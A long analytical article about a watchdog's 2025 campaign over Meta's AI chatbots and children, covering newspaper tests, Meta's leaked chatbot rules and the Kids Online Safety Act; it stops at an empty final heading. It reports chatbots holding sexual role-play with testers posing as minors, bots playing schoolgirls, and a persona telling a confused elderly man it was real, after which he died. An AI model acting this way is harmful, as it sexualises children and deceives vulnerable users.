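# The Parents Television and Media Council's campaign over Meta's AI chatbots and children

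## The council, Meta's chatbots and the first reports of sexual conversations (to early May 2025)

In 2025 the Parents Television and Media Council, an American media watchdog, campaigned against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over chatbots that held sexual or romantic conversations with minors. The campaign began in May, after the Wall Street Journal published tests of the chatbots, and ended in October, when the council filed for bankruptcy. The council wanted Meta to halt its chatbot until it had better safeguards, and wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty of care towards minors.

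### The council

L. Brent Bozell III, a conservative commentator, founded the council in 1995 as the Hollywood arm of his Media Research Center, as Meg James recounts in *Conservative TV watchdog Parents Television Council declares bankruptcy*. It was called the Parents Television Council until 2021, and its own releases kept the abbreviation PTC after the name changed. It described itself as nonpartisan. One of its first causes was to get broadcasters to reserve the 8 p.m. hour for family programmes. It hired analysts to watch prime-time television, published reports and rankings, and took its findings to advertisers and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters.

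The FCC can fine a station for airing indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. In 2003, people associated with the council complained to the FCC after the singer Bono swore during NBC's live broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards. The FCC's enforcement bureau rejected the complaints, ruling that the word was fleeting and did not describe anything sexual. The council appealed to the full commission, which reversed the bureau in March 2004 and held that any use of the word carried a sexual meaning (FCC, 2004). The commission imposed no fine because its earlier rulings had allowed such broadcasts, but it warned stations that they could now be fined.

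The council also relied on the volume of complaints. *A machine built for complaining* (2004), a post on the legal blog Overlawyered, cites an FCC estimate, obtained by the trade magazine Mediaweek, that the council filed 99.8 percent of all indecency complaints in 2003. In 2006 the Wall Street Journal examined the complaints behind a $3.6 million fine against CBS for an episode of the drama *Without a Trace*. All but three appeared to be form letters from the council, according to Technology Liberation Front's *WSJ article on FCC indecency complaints* (2006). In Fox News' *TV watchdogs bark about indecency*, critics said that most complainants had never seen the programme in question, and the council replied that a concerned person was behind every complaint. Both claims could be true. Form letters are good evidence that an organisation can mobilise people, but rather weak evidence of how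 many viewers took offence on their own.

The council relied on publicity and the threat of boycotts to influence advertisers. Tim Winter, its former president, told James that it had moved "tens of millions of dollars" towards family-friendly shows. Opponents called this censorship. In 1999 Tim Goodman, television columnist for the San Francisco Examiner, accused the council of wanting to remove from television everything it did not consider safe for families.

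Outsiders could not be sure how many people the council spoke for. In its 2005 annual report, the Parents Television Council said it had more than one million members. Patrick Salazar, its former vice president of development, said in 2010 that the council claimed 1.3 million members and that the real number was "barely 1%" of that. He said more than 750,000 of the supposed members had been in contact with it only once in 13 years. Winter replied that the allegations were full of false statements and that Salazar had demanded cash for his silence. Eggerton reported in *PTC, Former Exec Spar Over Allegations of Unethical Fundraising* that Salazar admitted asking for money but called it a normal severance agreement.

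The council's income fell from $4.7 million in 2007 to $1.6 million in 2023, James reports, as audiences moved to streaming and social media. The FCC regulates neither, so the council could not use FCC complaints against them. It campaigned in other ways, according to its own list of press coverage, *PTC in the News*. In December 2023 it put Meta on its annual "naughty list" along with HBO. During 2024 its staff argued for phone-free schools, applauded states that sued TikTok, and pushed for the Kids Online Safety Act. Melissa Henson, the vice president who would speak for the council on Meta's chatbots, had joined it in 1997 as an analyst documenting inappropriate television content, according to CUNY TV's *Melissa Henson*.

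### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta AI is Meta's general chatbot. In 2025 it ran on Llama, the company's family of large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. In September 2024 Meta (2024) said more than 400 million people used Meta AI each month, and by May 2025 the number was close to a billion. People used it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and Meta added a separate app on 29 April 2025 (Meta, 2025).

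AI characters are chatbots with a persona. Meta made some of them, and users made others with AI Studio, a tool Meta opened in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Its first examples, a chef who explains local dining customs and a dog that offers affirmations, were harmless. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create new characters but left the existing ones running.

Making one took no programming. In Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) the company tells creators to start with a short description, from which the software generates a name, a tagline and a picture. The creator then edits three pieces of text:

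- a description of who the character is
- instructions on how it behaves ("a corny dad who uses lots of puns" is one of Meta's examples)
- example responses for it to imitate

The underlying model stays the same, but it receives this text along with the user's messages and writes its replies to fit. Private characters needed no review. Characters meant for friends or for everyone first went into a review queue, where Meta could look at the character but not at the conversations people would later have with it.

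Language models can play characters easily. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that simulate a character's traits, way of speaking and decision-making preferences. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Llama, more than the other models tested, often adopted a human persona immediately when given a role-play prompt. When asked directly, the version tested, Llama 3.3 70B, would still describe itself as a language model, in one case as a language model that was "also an engineer". A rule against sexual content therefore has to hold when the written character and the user's story both push the model to stay in role.

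Meta introduced text-only personas based on celebrities in late 2023 and dropped them within a year. For the new celebrity voices, it offered actors millions of dollars for the right to record them, according to Fortune's *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (2024). CNN (2024) reported in September that John Cena, Judi Dench, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key had worked with the company to train the replicas. In the ordinary voice mode, the language model writes a reply, which the software then reads out in the chosen voice. (An experimental mode from April 2025 generates speech directly.) Choosing Cena's voice should therefore change only the sound of an answer. In the Journal's tests, though, the replies were also written in character, with references to Cena's wrestling career.

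Minors could easily access all this. Facebook and Instagram were open to anyone aged 13 or over, and both included Meta AI. Meta relied on the birth date users entered at sign-up, which a child could falsify. Parents would have learned little about the risk from Meta's *Parent's Guide to Generative AI*, which the organisation ConnectSafely wrote for the company. The edition of 29 April 2025 describes Meta AI as "available to everyone" and covers stickers, travel planning, privacy and factual errors, but not companionship or romantic role-play.

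### The Wall Street Journal's tests

On 26 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz under the headline "Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children". After hearing that people inside Meta were worried about the chatbots, the newspaper tested both Meta AI and characters that users had made. It held hundreds of conversations over several months, according to The Christian Post's *Meta's AI chatbots 'grooming' children through roleplay, sexually explicit convos, advocates warn*. Some testers posed as adults. Others posed as 13- to 17-year-olds, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. In some tests the user gave an age during the chat, and in others the account was registered to a minor. The difference matters because a safeguard based on the registered age doesn't protect a 14-year-old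 whose account is registered as an adult's.

In the best-known exchange, Meta AI, using Cena's voice, asked a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl whether she was ready, and moved on to a graphic sexual scenario after she said yes. In another test, a user asked what would happen if the police walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The chatbot, again as Cena, narrated his arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career. The model could therefore describe the correct legal consequence when asked, but this did not stop it from playing out the scene. Several accounts went further and took the answer as a sign that the chatbot knew it was doing wrong, though the exchange can be explained without assuming that.

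Bots also played minors. One user-made character, presented as a schoolgirl, engaged in sexual role-play with a tester posing as a middle school principal. The fullest public summary of the findings is a letter to Meta that the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025) sent a month later on behalf of officials from 28 states. According to the letter, several of Meta's own personas took part in sexual scenarios with adults, as did "the vast majority" of the user-made companions, which Meta had approved and was recommending as popular.

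Horwitz also reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the decisions, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen restrictions on the chatbots to make them more engaging, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Employees warned that this would give minors access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy, and adults access to bots posing as minors. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had neglected safeguards, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*. Meta had been public about the general direction. In March 2025 Ella Irwin, its head of generative AI safety, said at a conference that there had been an "overcorrection" in AI guardrails and that Meta wanted to allow more freedom of expression.

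Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, noted that the actors' contracts ruled out this kind of use. Bell had voiced Princess Anna in Disney's film *Frozen*, and the chatbot had used that character in romantic role-play with a user it addressed as a 12-year-old boy, according to Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*. Disney said it had never authorised this and told Meta to stop.

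### Meta's reply and its first restrictions

Meta did not deny that the conversations had taken place. Its spokesperson called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". In support, the company said its models had refused the Journal's prompts more than 50 times as often as they do in an average conversation. It also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over 30 days, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025).

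Even so, Meta changed the product, making some of the changes while Horwitz was still reporting. It blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. It also built a version of Meta AI for teen accounts that would not go beyond kissing. These measures did not always work. The Washington Stand's *AI Chatbots May Fuel Pedophiles' Fantasies* (2025), citing the Journal's report, says that bots sometimes declined at first and complied on a second attempt. Shortly before publication, the Journal still got one to play a track coach in a romantic relationship with a middle school student.

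On or shortly before Tuesday 29 April, Meta went further and blocked minors from AI Studio on Instagram. 404 Media reported in *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* that several test accounts registered as under 18 got an error page instead of AI Studio, while adult accounts still worked. The Journal's retests came before the block, so they don't show how well it worked. Like the earlier restrictions, the block relied on the age registered to the account.

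The Journal's tests establish that sexual conversations were possible with Meta's own chatbot as well as with characters made by strangers, and that saying one was 14 did not reliably prevent them. These findings hold even though the testers were adults deliberately seeking such conversations. The tests don't measure how often real minors had them, because the Journal chose its prompts and kept going after refusals. Meta's 50-fold figure is fair evidence of that persistence.

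The 0.02% figure equals one response in 5,000, but it doesn't show how many children received such responses, which a parent would want to know. The same total could come from a few teens having long sexual conversations or from a great many receiving one stray reply each. If Meta counted by registered age, as seems likely, the figure also leaves out minors who had signed up as adults.

An internal Meta document obtained by the Journal gives some reason to doubt the Meta spokesperson's suggestion that it took hours of manipulation to get inappropriate content from the chatbots. It described several cases in which the company's own testers got such content within a few prompts, even after telling the chatbot they were 13. Clare Morell, a fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute, told The Washington Stand that curious teens would ask the same sorts of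 questions. Her prediction is plausible, but she had no data on what teens actually typed.

### The first reactions

ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, published its own small test on 28 April. Its *Parent Advisory* describes a researcher posing as a 14-year-old who asked Meta AI what to wear on a date with someone she had met online. The chatbot encouraged the date. When she asked it to role-play the evening, it played a 24-year-old man, offered her wine, moved on to kissing and approved of her lying to her parents. This was one conversation, and the researcher proposed the role-play, so the test has the same limits as the Journal's work. But it was done by a different tester, her opening question was fairly ordinary, and the group printed screenshots. With the Heat Initiative, Design It For Us and sixteen other organisations, the group also launched an open letter demanding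 that Meta do more to protect children from sexual exploitation on its platforms.

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to Zuckerberg the next day. They asked Meta to stop deploying chatbots capable of "any form of sexual or romantic conversation with minors", which would also rule out chatbots that went no further than kissing. They also requested internal and external communications showing how Meta had made its decisions about the chatbots. The two were the Senate sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act, and they cited the chatbots as a reason to pass it, according to the letter excerpts in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Demand Accountability from Meta Following Bombshell Report* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

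## The demand for a halt and the case for the Kids Online Safety Act (May to July 2025)

The council's first statement on Meta's chatbots, *PTC Warns New Meta AI Chatbot Can Engage Kids in Sexually Explicit Conversations* (2025), came out on 6 May, a week after the two senators wrote to Zuckerberg. All its evidence came from the Wall Street Journal's tests, which the council quoted at length. Henson said that Meta "needs to halt its AI chatbot until it adds appropriate safeguards" and that Congress should reintroduce and pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

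She did not say whether the halt should also cover adults or what would count as an appropriate safeguard. Both points mattered because Meta had already restricted minors' accounts in April. The release does not mention those restrictions, so it is unclear whether the council thought them too weak or had overlooked them.

### How far the halt should go

The next day the council signed a stricter demand. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, published a letter to Zuckerberg from more than 80 organisations, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Public Citizen. They told Meta to stop offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, and to stop offering adults any companion that simulates a child or teen. They would not accept promises about parental controls or guardrails instead.

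This is hard to reconcile with the council's 6 May release, in which it would have accepted the chatbot's return once it had safeguards. The letter's further reason for a ban was that minors are more likely than adults to become emotionally dependent on a human-like chatbot. A perfect filter for sexual content would have met the council's own demand without addressing this concern. The council may simply have signed a coalition letter that went further than its own position.

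Henson gave a third version to the commentator Elisha Krauss for *AI is preying on children*, a Washington Examiner column dated 9 May. She said Meta should not make AI tools available to minors if it could not control the output or put effective filters in place. This would not affect adults' access, but it covers all AI tools, not just the chatbot. The demand depends on what counts as "effective", because no filter on a language model catches everything and Henson did not say what failure rate she would accept.

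On 15 May the American Parents Coalition (2025) asked four congressional committees to open a formal investigation into Meta and similar companies. Its director, Alleigh Marré, wanted baseline safety rules like those for car seats and bike helmets, but did not ask for a halt or for KOSA. An investigation would have been useful because almost everyone was relying on one newspaper's tests, and committees can compel a company to hand over documents. On 27 May officials from 28 states wrote to Meta to ask whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual role-play and whether it would end such role-play for users under 18. The South Carolina Attorney General's Office gave Meta until 10 June to answer.

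### Henson's argument

Henson made her full case in *Meta's AI Bots Put Children At Risk. Congress Can Keep Them Safe*, an opinion piece for The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. It probably appeared in mid-May 2025. She writes that Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, which it had done by 2 May. The piece is just above the column of 9 May in the Parents Television Council's list of press coverage, which runs roughly from newest to oldest. Henson doesn't mention that senators reintroduced KOSA on 14 May, so she may have written it before then.

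She starts with virtual reality, writing that the BBC found in 2017 that paedophiles were using the technology to view and store child sexual abuse material, years before Meta released its first headset. Within weeks of Meta launching its virtual worlds in 2021, users reported simulated harassment and gang rape. Meta nevertheless lowered the recommended minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10 in 2023. The date of the first headset is wrong, because Oculus, which Facebook had bought in 2014, began selling the Rift in 2016. This error doesn't affect the later events, which matter more to her argument.

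Henson cites a study in New Media & Society, which she says found that nearly one in five young users encountered grooming behaviour in Meta's virtual reality spaces and over 20% were exposed to violent or sexually explicit content. She doesn't give the study's title, authors or sample size, or say whether the researchers asked about Meta's products alone or virtual reality in general. If they asked about virtual reality in general, the figures would be weak evidence about Meta in particular.

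Henson then argues that the chatbots repeat the same failure. The comparison is evidence that Meta habitually launches products first and adds safeguards later, but the two harms arise differently. In virtual reality, other users did the grooming and Meta failed to stop them. With Meta AI, the company's own model wrote the sexual text, so Meta can't blame a stranger. User-made characters fall in between, because users designed them but Meta reviewed the public ones. Henson writes, in nearly the same words as the Fairplay letter, that some of the most popular companions were "designed to impersonate children and teens". However, a user designed the schoolgirl character in the Journal's tests.

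She attributes the pattern to profit, saying Meta "prioritized monetizing kids over keeping them safe". The reporting supports a slightly different motive, the fear of losing to competitors. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this", a remark the state officials also quoted. Henson had made a similar point to Krauss, saying that technology executives were driven to compete and too often built the product before the safeguards.

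Henson also claims that Meta was "pouring billions of dollars" into blocking child-safety bills, which looks far too high. Meta disclosed about $24 million in federal lobbying on all subjects for 2024. State lobbying and payments to trade groups would add to that, but she cites nothing that would bring the total near billions. Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, uses a more defensible measure in *The verdicts are in*, where she writes that Meta hired one lobbyist for every six members of Congress in a single year, which would be about 90 people.

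Henson concludes from this that Meta has no incentive to change without legal accountability. "No incentive" is too strong, since Meta restricted its chatbots in April without any new law, though only after a newspaper had started asking questions. But parents can't count on a newspaper to spend months investigating every new product. That is a reasonable case for some kind of legal duty, but whether KOSA was the right one depends on its text.

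### What KOSA would require

The centre of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) is the duty of care. A platform would have to take reasonable care in creating and implementing any "design feature", which means any component that leads minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively. Infinite scrolling and push notifications are typical examples. The purpose is to prevent and mitigate these harms:

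- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, when diagnosable and related to compulsive use
- patterns of compulsive use
- physical violence and severe online harassment
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, gambling products or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty would apply only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it. Platforms would not have to keep minors from content the minors deliberately search for or specifically request.

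A second set of rules would apply to users whom the platform knows to be minors, defined in the bill as people under 17. Their accounts would start with the most protective settings the platform offers. These settings cover contact from others, access to personal data, location sharing, recommendations and features that prolong use. Parents would get tools to view the settings, restrict purchases and limit time spent on the platform. For children under 13, the tools would be on by default, and parents could also change the settings.

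Henson told Daily Wire readers that KOSA would switch on the strongest parental controls and content filters by default. This is only partly right, because the bill would turn on parental tools by default only for children under 13 and does not require content filters. Platforms also would not have to disclose the content of a minor's messages, so parents would not see what a child and a chatbot had written to each other. ParentsTogether Action's *Meta AI chatbots present grooming and sexual exploitation risks* (2025) cites surveys in which only one in three parents of children who used AI chatbots knew about it. A tool that shows total time on Instagram would not reveal chatbot use to the other parents.

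Krauss's column also linked KOSA to age verification. The bill orders a government study of age checks at the device or operating-system level but expressly does not require platforms to verify anyone's age.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the whole law. State attorneys general could sue over the default settings, parental tools, disclosures and audits, but not over the duty of care, and the bill gives parents no right to sue. Most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if it had become law in May 2025, the duty of care would not have applied to Meta until November 2026, so KOSA could not have been the emergency measure that the council's talk of a halt suggested.

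An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it then stalled in the House, where Republican leaders said it might infringe on free speech. The sponsors revised it in December 2024 with help from Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X, but House Speaker Mike Johnson still would not bring it to a vote. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the December text on 14 May 2025. Apple endorsed it, and the leaders of both parties in the Senate joined as lead cosponsors.

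The council had asked for the reintroduction eight days earlier, but the sponsors had been pushing the bill for years and needed little prompting. In *PTC Commends Senate Reintroduction of Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), Henson again cited Meta's chatbot as a reason to pass it, along with reports that adults had paid teens to strip on TikTok's live video feature.

### Would KOSA cover the chatbots?

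The sponsors wrote KOSA with social media in mind, and it has no provision specifically about chatbots. How it would apply to them is therefore open to interpretation, and no court has ruled on the question.

The bill would apply more easily to a chatbot inside Instagram. It would cover any "online platform" that minors are likely to use, and Instagram clearly fits its definition of a platform as a service that predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content. Meta AI would then count as a design feature if it leads minors to spend more time on Instagram, and the Journal's report that Zuckerberg wanted more engaging chatbots would help to show that it does. Under the bill, a chat function that is incidental to a service's main purpose would not by itself make the service a platform, but Instagram would qualify without any chatbot.

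It is much more doubtful that KOSA would cover a separate chatbot app, such as the one Meta launched in April 2025, because a person writing to a language model is not taking part in a community forum. The law would also cover any "messaging application", a term the bill leaves undefined, so the FTC could argue that typing messages to a chatbot counts. That argument seems weak, since elsewhere the bill describes messaging as something that passes from a sender to a recipient. The law would more easily apply to an app where users publish characters or share conversations. As written, KOSA could cover a chatbot in one Meta app but not the same chatbot in another.

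Even on Instagram, sexual role-play does not fit the listed harms well. The bill defines "sexual exploitation and abuse" by reference to specific federal laws on coercion and enticement, child sexual abuse material, and trafficking. The enticement law covers getting a minor to take part in prostitution or illegal sexual activity, and the laws on abuse material cover images, so a written scene between a 14-year-old and a chatbot falls under neither. The federal offence that looks closest, knowingly sending obscene material to someone under 16, is not on the list. The definition could apply if a chatbot produced sexual images of a minor, or if its messages helped a real adult to abuse one.

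The bill's coverage of compulsive use is more likely to apply to chatbots. It defines compulsive use as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, learning or socialising, and a teen who stays up every night talking to a companion chatbot could fit that definition. So KOSA would deal better with the emotional dependence that worried the signatories of the Fairplay letter than with the sexual conversations that prompted the council's campaign.

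Meta could also use the exception for content that a minor specifically requests as a defence. This defence would be strong if a teen proposed the role-play, but weaker if the chatbot escalated an innocent conversation.

The default settings would do little about any of this. One of them limits contact from other users, but the bill defines a user as an individual who registers an account or creates a profile, which excludes AI characters. The limit on features that prolong use is more relevant. Meta's April restrictions relied on the registered birth date to identify minors, and KOSA could improve on that. Under the bill, a platform "knows" that someone is a minor if the circumstances fairly imply it. Meta would arguably know that a user is a minor if she told the chatbot she was 14, even if her account gave an older age.

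### The dispute over free speech

The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that some civil liberties groups argue the duty of care might violate the First Amendment, and it links to objections by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The main worry is that companies would be too cautious. Depression and eating disorders have many causes, so a platform that might face penalties for contributing to them has a reason to hide lawful posts about them, including helpful ones.

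Groups on both the right and the left opposed the bill. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for limited government, objected in *TPA Opposes the Re-introduction of the Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) that platforms would have to suppress content deemed harmful to children. Fight for the Future, a liberal group, feared the bill would harm online spaces where LGBTQ youth find support.

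The sponsors replied that KOSA would not "censor, limit or remove any content from the internet" and would give neither the FTC nor the states power to sue over speech. Daily Citizen's *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act* quotes their announcement. The bill's text partly supports them. It applies the duty to design features, and a clause forbids the government to enforce the duty based on viewpoints that users express in protected speech. These provisions answer the fear of a partisan FTC well, but they do less to address the fear that companies will remove too much on their own, because a cautious company doesn't wait for the government to object to a particular post.

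Chatbots make the sponsors' position harder to defend. Congress can regulate infinite scrolling without regulating what posts say, but a chatbot's main feature is the text it produces, so a rule on how Meta AI should respond to a 14-year-old who proposes a sexual scene would regulate what the chatbot says. If the duty of care covers such replies, the assurance that nobody could sue over content is too broad. If it doesn't, KOSA would not do what Henson wanted. The viewpoint clause would not resolve this, since it protects what users express and a model is not a user. A law written specifically for chatbots could have addressed the question directly, but the council did not ask for one in May.

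### The moratorium on state AI laws

In late June Henson turned to a Senate budget package that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. In Townhall's *Congress Is Handing AI Developers a Free Pass to Harm Kids* (2025), published on 28 June, she argued against the moratorium, citing the Journal's tests of Meta's chatbot and lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. Most of her examples were about social media, including teenagers who died after sextortion or after seeing large amounts of self-harm content. She argued that Congress had already waited too long once. She wrote that only one of about half a dozen bills to protect children online, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had passed both chambers.

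She did not repeat the demand for a halt or mention KOSA, but the column fits the campaign. KOSA would have left states free to give minors stronger protection, and the moratorium would have taken away much of that freedom over AI. Because KOSA's coverage of chatbots was uncertain, state laws were perhaps a more likely source of binding rules. The council was one of many opponents of the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

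## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the council's last appeals (August to October 2025)

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff should accept from the company's chatbots. The reporter was Jeff Horwitz, who had shown in the spring what testers could get the chatbots to write. He had moved to Reuters from the Wall Street Journal that summer.

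### What the Content Risk Standards allowed

Meta wrote the standards for the employees and contractors who built and trained its generative AI. The standards covered Meta AI and the AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. An acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the Reuters report as reprinted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that Meta would not adjust the model because of a merely acceptable reply. The people training the model were therefore to leave flirtatious replies to children alone, which made it likely that the model would keep producing them, although the standards did not instruct the chatbots to flirt.

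The main rule on children was that a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that the acceptable examples of role-play with a minor included one in which the chatbot leads the user to a bed. In another, an eight-year-old user undresses to the waist and asks what the chatbot thinks, and the acceptable reply praises the child's body at length. This reply was acceptable because the standards allowed a chatbot to describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness".

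Under Meta's rules, a chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Because Facebook and Instagram were open only to people aged 13 or over, the rule on desirability protected children who were not allowed to have accounts and left out the teens who were.

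Contractors would also have found the limits hard to apply. There is little difference between calling a child attractive and calling the same child desirable. The standards also dealt with individual replies, whereas role-play usually escalates over many messages, so each reply could stay within the rules while the conversation moved towards a sexual scene.

Meta set much firmer rules elsewhere in the standards. It told staff to reject outright a request for a nude picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and it barred the chatbot from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice.

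### Meta's claim that the passages were a mistake

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier in August. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but he admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document and kept the provisions allowing romantic role-play with adults.

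The passages do not look like a simple slip. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The passages set out a general rule with several examples, a stated reason and an age limit, which reviewers were less likely to miss than a single bad example in 200 pages. The rule was also still in the document more than three months after the Journal's investigation, although Meta had restricted sexual role-play for minors' accounts in April. Either nobody had checked the training rules against the new restrictions, or somebody had and saw no conflict.

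Internal messages from 2024 give another reason for doubt. They became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In March 2024, two employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. According to a February message, Zuckerberg believed that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teens. Stone cited this as evidence that Zuckerberg had wanted limits, and he accused the state of cherry-picking, Reuters reported.

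Stone's point is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that the passages were an error. Romance for minors without explicit sex is close to what the Content Risk Standards allowed, which suggests that the passages were planned. However, the messages don't show who drafted the passages, and the filing cited no messages written by Zuckerberg himself.

Business Insider later obtained the guidelines Meta's contractors were reportedly using after the change. The guidelines barred romantic role-play if the user was a minor or if the chatbot was asked to play one, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. They also barred advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact. This rule is much clearer than the old one because contractors no longer have to judge how sensual a reply is, but it still depends on knowing that the user is a minor.

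### How the rules differed from the spring tests

In April Meta had dismissed the Journal's conversations as "manufactured", but it could not say that about the standards, which it had written itself. The standards partly explain the Journal's test results. They allowed the milder romantic replies but not the graphic scenes that the Journal obtained with supposed 14-year-olds, which look like failures of enforcement.

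The standards don't show how often minors had such conversations. A company may write a rule for a situation that rarely comes up, and Reuters had no usage data to compare with Meta's figure of 0.02% for sexual content in replies to users under 18. Meta had not explained how it counted sexual content. If it counted only what its rules prohibited, the figure would have left out the romantic and sensual replies that the rules allowed.

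Horwitz's other report of 14 August is closer to ordinary use, though it concerns an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had had a stroke and was often confused, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", an AI character made by Meta. It told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit it, fell on the way and died of his injuries. His family gave Reuters the transcript of about a thousand words, in which the chatbot introduced the romance and he never asked for any. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but Wongbandue was a real user who wasn't testing the chatbot. In his own chats four months after Wongbandue's death, Horwitz found that Meta's personas routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them.

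The leak also sharpened the legal question that KOSA left open. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material is clearly different, morally, ethically and technically, from letting a user post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet". The Content Risk Standards covered what Meta's own model could write to a child, so they concerned content as well as design.

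### Other groups' demands in August

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a nonprofit that campaigns against pornography, trafficking and child sexual abuse, responded within a day. In *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (15 August 2025), the center's director, Haley McNamara, asked Congress to stop AI from grooming children or causing the sexual exploitation of users. She quoted the rule on "romantic or sensual" conversations and supported a congressional investigation into Meta, which could have established who had approved the passages and why. She didn't name a bill, so her request was less definite than the council's call for KOSA, but it was directed at AI itself.

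*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected nine responses by 18 August. Adam Billen of Encode AI and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media both wanted a legal ban on AI companions for minors. Billen also wanted companies that offer advanced AI to minors to publish their internal safety test results, since the public could not always rely on leaks. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that state attorneys general and the FTC could already act under laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Robert Mahari of Stanford opposed a wholesale ban. He worried that lawmakers would concentrate on age checks and leave lonely or confused adults with little protection.

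The council appears to have made no public statement about the leaked rules until 3 September, almost three weeks after the Reuters report. It also appears not to have asked the FTC or any other regulator to act, which is surprising for an organisation that had made its name by sending complaints to the FCC. The FCC had no authority over chatbots, but the FTC had some over Meta, and the council could have complained to it without waiting for Congress to pass KOSA.

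### The council's release of 3 September

The Parents Television and Media Council's *PTC Urges Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence Harms to Children* (2025) deals with the leaked rules in one clause. It comes in a list of four recent cases:

- Instagram's chatbot could help teens plan suicide
- Meta's chatbot could have "sensual chats with children"
- X had released a "spicy" chatbot that offered erotica to users as young as 12
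- a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenage boy's suicide

Instagram's chatbot is Meta AI, so the first two cases concern the same product. The claim about suicide probably came from Common Sense Media's (2025) risk assessment, published on 28 August, which recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

The clause on sensual chats describes only what the chatbot could do, which the Journal had already reported in April. It omits that Meta had approved such conversations in writing and had since removed the passages allowing them. The written approval was the best evidence so far for Henson's argument that Meta knowingly put children at risk.

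In the release, Henson asked Congress, which had just returned from its summer recess, to pass KOSA, and she asked technology companies to put "stringent safeguards on all AI products that children can access". She no longer called for the halt she had sought in May, and she made no demands specific to Meta.

Widening the demand made sense because a halt at Meta would have done nothing for a teen using ChatGPT or X, and the release mentions that 44 attorneys general had just warned the AI companies as a group. But the new demand was also weaker. A company can comply with a call to halt a product only by halting it, which anyone can check. Henson did not define "stringent," so almost any company could say that its safeguards already met that standard.

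KOSA would have applied most easily to the first of the four cases, suicide advice on Instagram, and much less clearly to ChatGPT or the sensual chats. The council still did not ask for a law written for chatbots, which could have covered all four.

### The post of 12 September

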